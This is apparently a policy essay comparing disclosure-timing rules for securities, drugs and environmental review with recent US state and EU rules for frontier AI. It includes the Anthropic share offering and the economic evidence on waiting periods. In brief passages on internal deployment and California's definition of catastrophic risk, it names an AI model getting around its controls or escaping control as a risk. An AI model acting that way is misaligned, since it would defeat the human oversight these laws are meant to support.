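# Disclosure timing rules in drug approval, securities offerings and environmental review as precedents for frontier AI

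## The stages of an AI release and when disclosure falls due

Disclosure timing rules set when a company or public agency must reveal what it knows about something it plans to test, sell or build. US law has applied such rules to securities (shares, bonds and similar investments) and new drugs since the 1930s, and to federal projects that affect the environment since 1970. In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted their own rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the European Union, independent experts finished a code of practice with similar aims in July 2025.

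The date of a disclosure determines what readers can still do with the information. Suppose a developer's safety report describes a weakness that lets users extract help with a cyberattack. If the report is published a month before release, an official or an outside researcher could press the developer to fix the weakness or delay the release. If it is published a month after, people can only use it to limit the damage or work out who is to blame.

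### From training run to released weights

To train a frontier model, a developer runs a very large body of data through a computing cluster and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Further rounds of training then make the raw model useful. All three states set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and the later rounds. A model can therefore cross the threshold after its original training has ended. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) flags this for companies that modify existing models.

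Internal use (or internal deployment) usually comes next, when the developer's own staff use the model for code, research or company systems, often before any customer sees it. A model used only in-house can still cause harm, because thieves could copy its weights and the model could get around its controls. California requires large developers to plan for both risks and to send the state periodic summaries of the risks they find in internal use.

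In a limited preview, the developer gives access to selected outsiders, who may be safety testers, customers who want a head start, or, quite often, both. General release opens the model to anyone with an account, through an app or a programming interface. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, so it can still add a filter, restrict a feature or withdraw the model. Withdrawal prevents further use but does not undo what users have already done.

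A developer may update a released model by training it further, connecting it to new tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Any of these updates can change what the model is able to do, sometimes without a change of name. Every timing rule for AI therefore needs to define when an updated model becomes a new one.

Some developers also release the weights for anyone to download. The developer can later take down the download page, but existing copies will keep working, and their owners can retrain them to remove safeguards. Not every model reaches this stage, and some reach it on the day of general release, so the stages are not a strict sequence. They matter for disclosure timing mainly because they differ in how much the developer can still correct: nearly everything during training, a good deal while it hosts the model, and almost nothing once the weights are out.

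### Trigger, audience and force

A description of a disclosure rule should separate three features: how long before release the disclosure is due, who receives it, and whether the recipient can block the release. People often call a rule "early" or "strict" without specifying these. A duty of "pre-deployment disclosure", for example, could mean a web page published one minute before launch, or a confidential file that a regulator studies for months and may reject.

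The trigger is the event that makes disclosure due. It can be an experiment, a decision, an offer, a sale, or a later event such as an injury. The audience is whoever receives the information. A regulator can read trade secrets and dangerous technical details in confidence, whereas public disclosure reaches many more readers but usually contains less information.

The force of a disclosure rule is what the discloser must do before going ahead. Under the weakest version, it publishes or files the document and proceeds at once. Under a file-and-wait rule, it must wait for a period to end or a formal step to occur, and the regulator can object in the meantime. Under a permission rule, it cannot proceed until the regulator agrees. The last two are easy to confuse, but they differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under a pure file-and-wait rule, the discloser can go ahead when the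 period ends, while under a permission rule it must keep waiting.

These features vary independently, so an early trigger can come with little force. The first draft of the EU code, for example, would have required developers of the most capable models to notify the EU two weeks before training started, according to the news site The Decoder. An earlier trigger gives an authority more time but less evidence, since a notice sent before training can hardly include test results for the model.

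### Three older regimes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires disclosure at several stages of a drug's development and sale. A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people must first send the agency an investigational new drug application (IND), and it may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, it must submit a new drug application (NDA), with its evidence and proposed labeling, and obtain approval. After approval, it must continue to report side effects. The same drug is therefore subject to a file-and-wait rule, then a permission rule, then duties that later events trigger. The company discloses mainly to the regulator at every stage, while doctors and patients mostly depend on the label.

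Securities law relies far more on the public to read what is disclosed. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part is the prospectus, the document for investors. Sales may begin only at effectiveness, when the registration statement takes legal force. The SEC's staff examine whether the disclosure is adequate but do not rule on whether the shares are a good buy, so a company may lawfully sell shares in a terrible business if it describes the business honestly.

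In environmental review, a decision by the government itself triggers disclosure. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS) before a major action with significant environmental effects, such as building a dam or granting a permit for a mine. The agency must make the study public and consider it before deciding. However, it needs nobody's permission under NEPA and may choose a project it knows will be damaging. To the extent that the law works, it does so by making the effects known while the agency can still choose differently.

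### What AI law requires at release

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA's archive copy, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), contains the rule that the other two states later adopted. A developer that deploys a new frontier model, or an existing one that it has substantially modified, must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with," the deployment. A system card, the document in which developers usually report a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, can serve as that report.

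How much the public learns depends on the developer's size. Every frontier developer must give its web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. That is little more than a product sheet. Only a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million counting its affiliates, must also summarize the following:

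- its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took under its own published safety framework.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. A smaller company whose model passes the computing threshold does not have to publish a risk summary at release, however capable the model is.

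SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a model, which means letting any outside party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. It gives mostly clear results for the stages above. Internal use triggers no report because no third party is involved. General release triggers one, and so does releasing the weights, which lets others modify and copy the model. The exclusion covers a security firm that receives the model for two weeks of testing. Access for customers who build the model into their products counts as deployment even if there are only twenty of them, because the definition sets no minimum number of users.

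A preview is hard to classify when customers use the model for real work and also report its faults. The classification depends on the preview's primary purpose, but the statute provides no test for determining it. A developer that wants more time before publishing has a reason to describe such a preview as an evaluation.

Developers have even more discretion over when an update requires a new report, because SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". A large developer sets its own threshold and must explain in its framework how it determines that a modification meets it.

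New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the Act's original text, repeats California's publication duty and definition of "deploy" nearly word for word. The original, which the governor signed in December 2025, went further. According to Cooley, it prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The March 2026 amendments removed that prohibition, which had made some releases unlawful no matter how much the developer disclosed. It was not a permission rule, because no official had to approve a release in advance.

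Illinois followed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes its statute as going a significant step further than the other two because it requires an independent audit of compliance each year. The audit changes less for timing, since it need not precede any particular release. The publication duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is again the same as California's, except that risk summaries must be machine-readable and the exclusion from "deploy" also covers access for "researching" the model.

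The start date of the Illinois duty is open to some doubt. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's briefing, lists transparency reports among the obligations that begin in 2028. The statute applies the 2028 date only to safety frameworks and audits, so the more natural reading is that reports fall due from 2027. A large developer may have little to summarize at first, because the reports summarize risk assessments conducted under its safety framework, which Illinois does not require until 2028.

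New York and Illinois both prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but contains nothing about what the model can do. The two legislatures were evidently willing to make release conditional on a filing that identifies the developer, but they did not extend that condition to information about the model's safety.

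The EU's rule requires disclosure mainly to a regulator. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that developers may sign to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment, and it must finalize its safety framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must also give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report "by the time" the model reaches the market. The report is much fuller than the American summaries. It includes all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the developer's plans for extending the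 model over the next six months.

The company may still deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company judges the risks acceptable and describe any material changes the model brings to the wider risk landscape. The detailed test results and outside evaluators' reports can follow, so the regulator may not have them when the model is released.

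The Code sets a firmer sequence for updates than the state laws do. When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier case for safety, it must finish a new assessment and an updated report before offering the changed version. However, the AI Office may still receive the updated report after the launch, and the public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's standard of risk management goes far beyond current industry practice. That may well be right about the work a developer must do before release, but much less so about when outsiders can check it.

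### What "concurrently" permits

All three state laws allow a developer to publish its report at the same moment it deploys the model. A developer can release a 200-page system card and the model together and comply in full, so researchers, customers and state officials may only start reading once the model is in use. No state office receives the report in advance, and there is no waiting period. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine summarizes the Illinois duty as one to file reports "before deploying", which omits the option to file at the same time. A developer may publish earlier or show outside testers the findings beforehand, but both are voluntary.

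The lack of an interval between disclosure and release is not necessarily a defect if the law's purpose is to collect evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California should implement SB 53, presents the statute as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform future policy. A report published on launch day serves that purpose about as well as one published a month earlier. The developer must still have its summaries ready by release and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

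This defense is fairly convincing for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still quickly fix a problem that a reader spots after release. It seems far weaker for released weights, because the first outside reader of the report may discover a flaw that the developer could have fixed just before release but no longer can. The state laws nevertheless treat both kinds of release alike.

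Time to read a disclosure before release would not be a complete remedy either. If California required publication 30 days before release but gave no one authority to object, critics could use the month only to persuade or embarrass the developer. That might matter a lot or very little, and we cannot tell which from the trigger alone. The table below therefore lists trigger, audience and force separately.

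| Regime | Trigger | Audience | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug testing (IND) | First test on people | FDA | File and wait 30 days; FDA may object |
| Drug sales (NDA) | Sale | FDA; the public mainly through the label | Obtain permission |
| Securities offerings | Public offer and sale | SEC and investors | File and wait for effectiveness before selling |
| Environmental review (NEPA) | Federal agency's decision | The agency itself, other agencies and the public | Finish and publish the study before deciding; no permission needed under NEPA |
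| California, SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Public | Publish and proceed at once |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Public | Publish and proceed at once; large developers need an ownership statement on file |
| Illinois (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California, with a wider research exclusion | Public | Same as New York |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Placing a model on the EU market | AI Office; public summary only where necessary | File and proceed; full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim report |

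## 1933 to 1962: waiting periods before securities and drugs could be sold

Two scandals, one over worthless shares and one over a poisonous medicine, led Congress to require sellers to submit information and then wait before selling. The Securities Act of 1933 set the wait at 20 days for companies selling new shares to the public, and the drug law of 1938 set it at 60 days for manufacturers of new medicines. Congress abandoned this file-and-wait arrangement for drugs in 1962 but has kept it for securities.

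### The 20-day clock for securities

Under Section 8(a) of the 1933 Act, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a company's registration statement takes effect on the twentieth day after the company files it, and sales may then begin. Another section of the Code forbids offering the shares before filing. Since 1940 the SEC has been able to choose an earlier effective date after considering, among other things, how much the public already knows about the company and how easily investors can understand what it is selling.

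If a company amends its registration statement during the waiting period, the law treats the whole statement as filed on the day of the amendment and the period starts over, unless the SEC ordered or consented to the change. Without this rule, a company could file a harmless statement, wait 19 days and add the bad news just before sales could begin.

The SEC can also delay a registration statement that is plainly incomplete or inaccurate in some material respect. It can notify the company within ten days of filing, hold a hearing within another ten days, and refuse to let the statement take effect until the company corrects it. If the SEC discovers a material falsehood or omission later, even after sales have begun, it can suspend the statement with a stop order. It may demand the company's books while it decides whether to issue a stop order, and obstructing that inquiry is sufficient grounds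 for one.

All these powers concern how the investment is described, not whether it is a good investment, and companies must print a disclaimer to that effect on the prospectus. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, filed an amended registration statement, *S-1/A-2*, in November 2026. Its disclaimer states that no regulator has approved the shares or "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Claiming otherwise is a crime. The SEC does not vouch for the prospectus even after its staff have spent months reading it.

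Companies rarely let their registration statements take effect automatically after 20 days. They prevent it with a standard clause, which also appears on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The clause delays effectiveness until the company files a further amendment invoking section 8(a) or the SEC sets a date. SEC staff send comment letters asking for corrections or fuller explanations, and the company answers with amendments. Once the staff have no more questions, the company asks the SEC to declare the statement effective. A company could ignore the letters and let the statement take effect after 20 days, but its shares would then go on sale with the staff's objections unanswered, and the SEC could issue a stop order.

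This usually works like a permission rule, but companies can go ahead when the regulator is absent, an option that a drug maker waiting for the FDA does not have. During the federal shutdown of autumn 2025, when most SEC staff were on furlough, several companies, including the travel-software firm Navan, dropped the delaying clause and went public after the 20 days had passed.

### Drugs: from automatic effect to approval

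In the autumn of 1937, more than 100 Americans, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide. The manufacturer had dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing the mixture for toxicity, and no law required a test. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the label was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none.

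The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to file an application before selling a new drug. The application had to include reports of safety tests, the ingredients, the manufacturing methods and sample labels. It took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government needed longer to study the evidence, in which case the government could postpone the date to at most 180 days after filing. After a hearing, the government could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or showed the drug to be unsafe.

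The timing is similar to the securities rule's, but the grounds for objection are different. Officials could now hold up a drug because the drug itself was bad, even if the application was candid. A legislature can therefore let applications take effect automatically on a set date without limiting the regulator to questions of disclosure.

Congress rewrote the drug rule in October 1962, soon after thalidomide, a sedative the FDA had kept off the American market, caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Manufacturers now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "substantial evidence", which Congress defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts.

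The 1962 amendments also changed what happened when the FDA did not act on an application. Under the 1938 rule, the application took effect automatically, so a drug could go on sale because an overworked reviewer had not finished the file. After 1962, the FDA had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, and if it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. Companies therefore had a strong incentive to supply whatever would speed up the review. The AI Now Institute, a research group that examined the FDA as a model for AI regulation, attributes much of the agency's power to this control over access to the market.

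A company submits a proposed label with its drug application, and the FDA judges whether the drug is safe and effective for the uses and doses on that label. The FDA can refuse a drug whose label is false or misleading, so it and the company settle the warnings and permitted claims before the first sale. After that, according to the AI Now Institute, the agency's leverage drops significantly. An AI developer, by contrast, does not have to agree on the wording of its system card with anyone.

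### Did the gates help buyers?

Economists have argued about this for more than sixty years. Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, made the first serious attempt to measure the effect of the 1933 Act. He took new industrial stocks from before the Act (1923 to 1928, issues above $2.5 million) and after it (1949 to 1955, above $5 million) and followed their prices for five years. To remove booms and slumps, he divided each price change by that of the market as a whole. If registration had improved the quality of new shares, buyers should have done better in the later period. His original figures for common stocks, with the issue year set at 100, were as follows:

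| Years after issue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1923–28 issues | 81.9 | 65.1 | 56.2 | 52.8 | 58.5 |
| Average, 1949–55 issues | 81.6 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 69.6 |
| Standard deviation, 1923–28 issues | 43.7 | 46.7 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 65.1 |
| Standard deviation, 1949–55 issues | 23.9 | 27.7 | 31.0 | 30.9 | 38.9 |

In both periods, new shares lost almost a fifth of their value relative to the market within a year. The later issues did better after that, but the gap was statistically significant only in the third and fourth years. Stigler attributed the gap mainly to shares issued in 1928, which made up a third of his earlier sample and were soon hit by the Great Depression. He concluded that registration "had no important effect on the quality of new securities", and guessed that its full costs could reach 5% of the value of a new stock issue.

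According to the securities-law scholar Joel Seligman, Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected errors in Stigler's data and found that the later issues did better in all five years. Stigler's own recalculation put them ahead in four. Some of these differences were still too small to be significant, and the comparison ignored dividends and differences in how strongly each share responds to the market. The corrected averages are probably weak evidence for the Act rather than evidence against it.

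The narrower spread of outcomes was significant in every year, and Stigler called it "most puzzling". He suspected that the SEC had driven young companies away. Firms less than three years old accounted for 38 of 53 common stock issues from 1923 to 1927, but only 6 of 26 from 1949 to 1954. Friend and Herman thought that better information had left investors with fewer surprises, and that fewer risky shares came to market because buyers could now see the risk. Seligman sides with them and points out that Stigler himself had, in 1961, called price dispersion a measure of ignorance.

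Simon (1989), in *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information*, offers better evidence on this point. Her tests control for whether a company had issued stock before and whether a third party had appraised the issue, which partly addresses the concern about young companies. The spread of abnormal returns, which she treats as investors' forecast errors, was still significantly lower after the Act. She also found that investors had formed rational expectations even before 1933 in markets where information was easy to obtain. If this is right, compulsory disclosure matters most where outsiders would otherwise struggle to get information.

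*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the best-known study of the 1962 drug amendments, concluded that they harmed patients overall. The economist Sam Peltzman used data from before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs a market of a given size would produce, then projected that relationship forward. Companies introduced roughly 40 drugs with new active ingredients a year in the United States before the amendments and about 16 a year afterward, far fewer than he had projected. He found little evidence that the missing drugs were mostly useless, and estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

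Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of efficacy. Over the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The law may well explain part of the American decline, but not all of it.

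Another objection is that Peltzman inferred a drug's value from what doctors and patients kept buying, even though Congress had acted because these buyers often could not tell which drugs worked. With help from the National Academy of Sciences, the FDA later reviewed drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

None of this research measures the effect of the waiting period alone. The 1933 Act also required companies to publish their accounts and made them liable for false statements. The 1962 amendments introduced the efficacy test and, at the same time, ended the rule that applications took effect automatically on a set date. A law that added the test but kept the automatic date might have cut the number of new drugs nearly as much, or hardly at all. Anyone who cites Simon for an AI waiting period, or Peltzman against one, is therefore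 relying on a result about a much broader set of changes.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its offering document on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It filed publicly almost five months later, and the remaining steps followed quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days before effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Confidential draft goes to the SEC | 170 |
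| 26 October | Public registration statement | 23 |
| 2 November | Amendment with third-quarter results and new text on AI safety | 16 |
| 10 November | Amendment stating that the company has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress | 8 |
| 17 November | Amendment with an estimated price of $70 to $78 a share | 1 |
| 18 November | SEC declares the statement effective; Anthropic sets the price at $83 | 0 |

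Trading began on 19 November, which the 20-day rule alone would not have allowed. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November, so a restarted 20-day period would have run until 7 December. The SEC used its discretion and, as Anthropic (2026) reported, declared the statement effective on 18 November. Investors had more than three weeks to read the main document but only a day to read the last revision.

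Financial news that buyers would have wanted came out during the wait. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the amendment of 2 November disclosed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

The safety disclosure changed even more. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as a "voluntary framework" for catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the paragraph on this subject:

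- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it disclosed that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

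The system card for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated one day before that last version. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But he found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The determination was in the share prospectus, so someone who read only the system card would have missed it.

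Even the prospectus left out most of what an outsider would need to check the claim, including which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when. It is also unclear why Anthropic revised the paragraph. METR, an independent evaluator, had argued on 5 November that the company's August public risk report understated the acceleration, and SEC staff may have asked questions too. The SEC normally publishes its comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, which here means mid-December, about a month after the sale.

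Outside readers used the time to examine the filing. On 28 October, three weeks before the shares went on sale, Mowshowitz (2026) published *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the kind he usually gives system cards. He accused the company of "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Five days later, Anthropic added its new text on AI safety. There is no evidence that he or any other critic caused the change, but criticism can only have that effect if it arrives before the sale is complete.

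However, the waiting period delayed only the sale of shares. Mythos 5.2 was already on the market, and securities law did not require Anthropic to pause the research described in its new paragraph.

### What a wait would add to AI releases

Under a version of the 1933 rule for AI, a developer would file its transparency report, wait perhaps 20 days and then release the model, unless a regulator found the report materially incomplete or inaccurate. No official would have to decide whether the model is safe. California requires developers to publish the report by the moment of release, but a waiting period would let them correct it while a correction could still affect the launch. If a large developer summarized its tests for help with biological weapons but left out the ones for cyberattacks, an official could demand the missing results during the wait, and researchers could point out what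 they imply.

An obvious objection to disclosure is that a safety report may contain details that help attackers or competitors. The SEC had Anthropic's draft in confidence for 147 days, and the public then had the filing for 23 days. An AI regulator could avoid this problem in a similar way, by reading the full test results in private and having a public version released some weeks before the model.

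Amendments seem harder to handle. Developers may keep adjusting a model and its safeguards until shortly before launch. If every adjustment restarted the waiting period, a developer that fixed a weakness on day 19 would have to wait another 20 days, which would discourage late fixes. The securities rule avoids this problem because the SEC can waive the restart. An AI regulator would need the same discretion, and staff who can tell a harmless repair from a new capability.

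Delay also has drawbacks, as Stigler complained about registration. Three weeks is a much larger part of a model's commercial life than of a company's, and users go without the model's benefits while they wait. A delay is easier to justify for released weights than for a model that the developer still hosts.

But disclosure under the 1933 Act protects people who can decline to buy, and changing the length of the waiting period would not extend that protection to others. An investor who reads an alarming prospectus can avoid the risk by not buying, whereas a hospital hit by a cyberattack had no chance to decline the model that helped the attacker. The AI Now Institute makes a related point about AI in hiring, insurance and health care, where the people on whom an organization uses a system are often not the ones who chose it, so disclosure to the buyer does little for them. A pure disclosure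 rule would give the regulator no ground for stopping a release if the developer honestly described a serious danger and then waited 20 days.

The 1938 drug rule addresses this better, because officials could object to the danger itself, and a drug could still be sold if they didn't object. But applying the rule to AI would require someone to define an unacceptable model. The FDA judges a drug against end points, which are agreed measures of success for a particular disease. The AI Now Institute concedes that nobody knows the full range of uses for a general-purpose model, so it is hard to say what the tests should measure.

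Reviewing frontier models before release would also require enough staff to finish on time. With only a dozen reviewers, automatic approval on a fixed date would let most models through unread, while requiring affirmative approval would effectively ban new releases. The 1938 Act compromised by setting a short automatic date, which officials could postpone up to a fixed limit for the few applications that worried them.

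## Bans on promotion before disclosure

US law restricts what companies may say about new shares and new drugs before the prospectus or drug label exists, because these documents do little good if the seller has already won the buyer over. An investor who decided to buy after reading a flattering interview, for example, may barely glance at the prospectus three weeks later. The restrictions cover true statements as well as false ones, which makes them much harder to defend than a ban on lying.

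### Section 5 and the quiet period

Section 5 of the Securities Act divides a public offering into three periods. Before the company files its registration statement, it may not offer the shares, orally or in writing. During the waiting period after filing (20 days by default), it may make offers but not sales, and any written offer must be a preliminary prospectus filed with the SEC. Once the registration statement takes effect, the company may sell the shares and hand out other written sales material if the buyer receives the final prospectus with or before that material. Lawyers call a breach of these limits "gun-jumping".

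When it revised the rules, the SEC (2005) explained that the limits "do not depend on the accuracy of the information". Congress wanted investors to learn about an offering mainly from the prospectus, which must describe the offering's risks as well as its attractions.

The Act defines an offer as any attempt to sell a security for value or any solicitation of an offer to buy one. The SEC interprets this to include publicity that "conditions the market" by stirring up interest in the company before the sale, even if the publicity never mentions shares. Whether a magazine profile does this depends on the circumstances, so many companies about to go public refuse all interviews. This silence is called the "quiet period", a term the securities laws do not define. The SEC's public explainer, *Quiet Period*, dates it from when a company files its registration statement to when the statement takes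 effect, but cautious companies go quiet earlier because the limits are strictest before filing.

Salesforce, a software company, delayed its public offering in 2004 after the New York Times published an article about it on 9 May. According to *Renewed Gun-Jumping with the Return* (2004), a post on a securities lawyers' website, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told the reporter that the SEC prohibited him from hyping the offering, then discussed the software business and his competitors anyway. Salesforce halted the offering on 13 May and completed it about six weeks after the article appeared. The post says Salesforce and SEC staff agreed to the delay, whereas CRN's *Google Playboy Article May Raise Concerns* reports that the SEC forced it.

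Salesforce denied breaking the law. It conceded only that the article had presented facts "in isolation" and left out many of the related risks, according to its filing, quoted in Internet News' *Salesforce.com Hits Bump on Road to IPO*. The delay was meant to let the article's effect fade. Brian Lane, a former head of the SEC division that reviews offerings, told Business Recorder that cooling-off periods are "how they counter hype".

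Google's founders gave Playboy an interview on 22 April, a week before the company filed its registration statement. The magazine published it in August, shortly before Google began taking bids for its shares. Google added the whole interview to its prospectus as an appendix, along with a new risk warning in which *Google to Playboy* (2004) counted three corrections to the founders' statements. Google denied that the interview violated securities law, but warned that it might have to buy shares back if a court disagreed. CNN/Money (2004) cited a report that the SEC would not delay the offering.

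Google's remedy seems better for investors than Salesforce's. Salesforce's six weeks of silence gave readers of the Times article no new facts, while Google's appendix put the founders' remarks beside the corrections and the risks, in a document for which Google was legally liable.

### From silence to conditions

The original 1933 Act was even stricter and banned all offers until the registration statement took effect. A company could file a prospectus but could not use it to solicit buyers during the waiting period, which made it hard for investors to study the offering in time. In 1954, Congress allowed oral offers and preliminary prospectuses during that period.

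The SEC's reform of 2005 went much further. It created safe harbors, categories of speech that a company can use without fear of gun-jumping:

- Any company may speak more than 30 days before filing if it does not mention the offering.
- A private company may continue its usual factual announcements and product advertising, aimed at customers rather than investors.
- A company that already reports to the SEC may also continue to publish its usual forecasts.

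Companies with at least $700 million of shares in public hands, or $1 billion of recent registered debt, may make offers at any time. The SEC reasoned that analysts and journalists already follow such companies closely, so one more announcement is less likely to stir up interest in their securities.

The reform also introduced the free writing prospectus, a written offer outside the official prospectus, such as an email or a recorded presentation. Most companies may now use one once they have filed a registration statement, rather than waiting until the sale. It must not conflict with the registration statement. The company must tell readers where to find the official prospectus, and often has to file the free writing prospectus with the SEC. A company going public generally has to supply the official prospectus along with it.

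In 2012, the JOBS Act let companies with annual revenue below $1 billion "test the waters" by asking large institutional investors, before or after filing a registration statement, whether they might buy the securities. The SEC extended this to all companies in 2019, but these conversations exclude small investors.

| Period | 1933 | From 1954 | Since the 2005, 2012 and 2019 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
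| Before filing | No offers | No offers | Large listed companies may make offers; any company may sound out large institutions |
| Waiting period | No offers | Oral offers and preliminary prospectuses | Free writing prospectuses as well, on conditions |
| After effectiveness | Sales, with a final prospectus | Same | Same, with easier electronic delivery |

The SEC may loosen these rules further. In May 2026, it proposed giving every exchange-listed company the freedoms that it now reserves for large, established ones. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets Through Regulatory Simplification*, SEC Chair Atkins calls the remaining rules a "spider web" and repeats a former SEC official's question about whether the law needs to regulate offers at all.

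### Drugs before approval

Section 312.7 of the FDA's regulations bars a company that is testing an unapproved drug from claiming "in a promotional context" that the drug is safe or effective for the use under study. The company also may not sell or test-market the drug. The trials are supposed to establish whether the drug is safe and effective, and most drugs that enter human trials are never approved. A company that could advertise success before the trials ended would also have less reason to finish them.

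The same regulation protects the "full exchange of scientific information", including in the general press. A company may publish its trial results in a journal, present them at a conference and describe them in a press release. It can usually report how many patients improved but cannot call the drug an effective treatment. Whether a statement counts as promotion depends heavily on context. In 2022, the FDA sent a warning letter to CytoDyn, a small biotechnology company, because its chief executive had promoted its experimental drug as a COVID-19 treatment in a video interview.

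In December 2022, Congress made a further exception through the Pre-approval Information Exchange Act. The Act lets companies give information about an unapproved product to insurers and to the committees that decide which drugs a health plan covers. Insurers set budgets and premiums long before a drug arrives, so they want to know early which drugs are coming and what they may cost. Companies must state that the FDA has not approved the product and describe how far development has progressed. They may not present study results selectively, must explain the studies' material limitations, and must send an update if the information becomes materially outdated. The exception does not cover patients or most doctors, presumably because Congress thought them less able to judge promotional claims critically.

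### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment protects advertising, though less strongly than political speech. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may ban advertising that is misleading or promotes something illegal. To restrict any other advertising, it must have a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without limiting more speech than necessary.

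Bans on truthful drug promotion have fared badly under this test. In *Thompson v. Western States* (2002), the Court considered a law that let pharmacies sell custom-mixed drugs without FDA approval as long as they did not advertise them. It struck down the advertising ban 5–4 because the government could have limited the sales instead of the speech. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing but left them available for other purposes. The Court applied heightened scrutiny because the law singled out certain speakers and messages, and struck it down.

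A federal appeals court extended this reasoning in *United States v. Caronia* (2012). Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, had promoted the narcolepsy drug Xyrem for conditions its label did not cover. Doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for such uses. The court overturned his conviction 2–1, holding that the government could not prosecute him merely for truthful speech about a lawful use. Judge Debra Livingston dissented, arguing that the government had used his words as evidence of the company's intended use for the drug, which drug law has long allowed. She added that if companies could freely promote unapproved uses, they would have little reason to test them.

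Defenders of the ban on promoting investigational drugs can argue with good reason that *Caronia* doesn't apply, because Xyrem was already lawfully on sale. A company may not market an investigational drug at all, so an advertisement for one promotes an illegal sale. Defenders can also cite *Nicopure Labs v. FDA* (2019), in which another appeals court let the FDA require e-cigarette makers to get authorization before claiming that their products are less risky.

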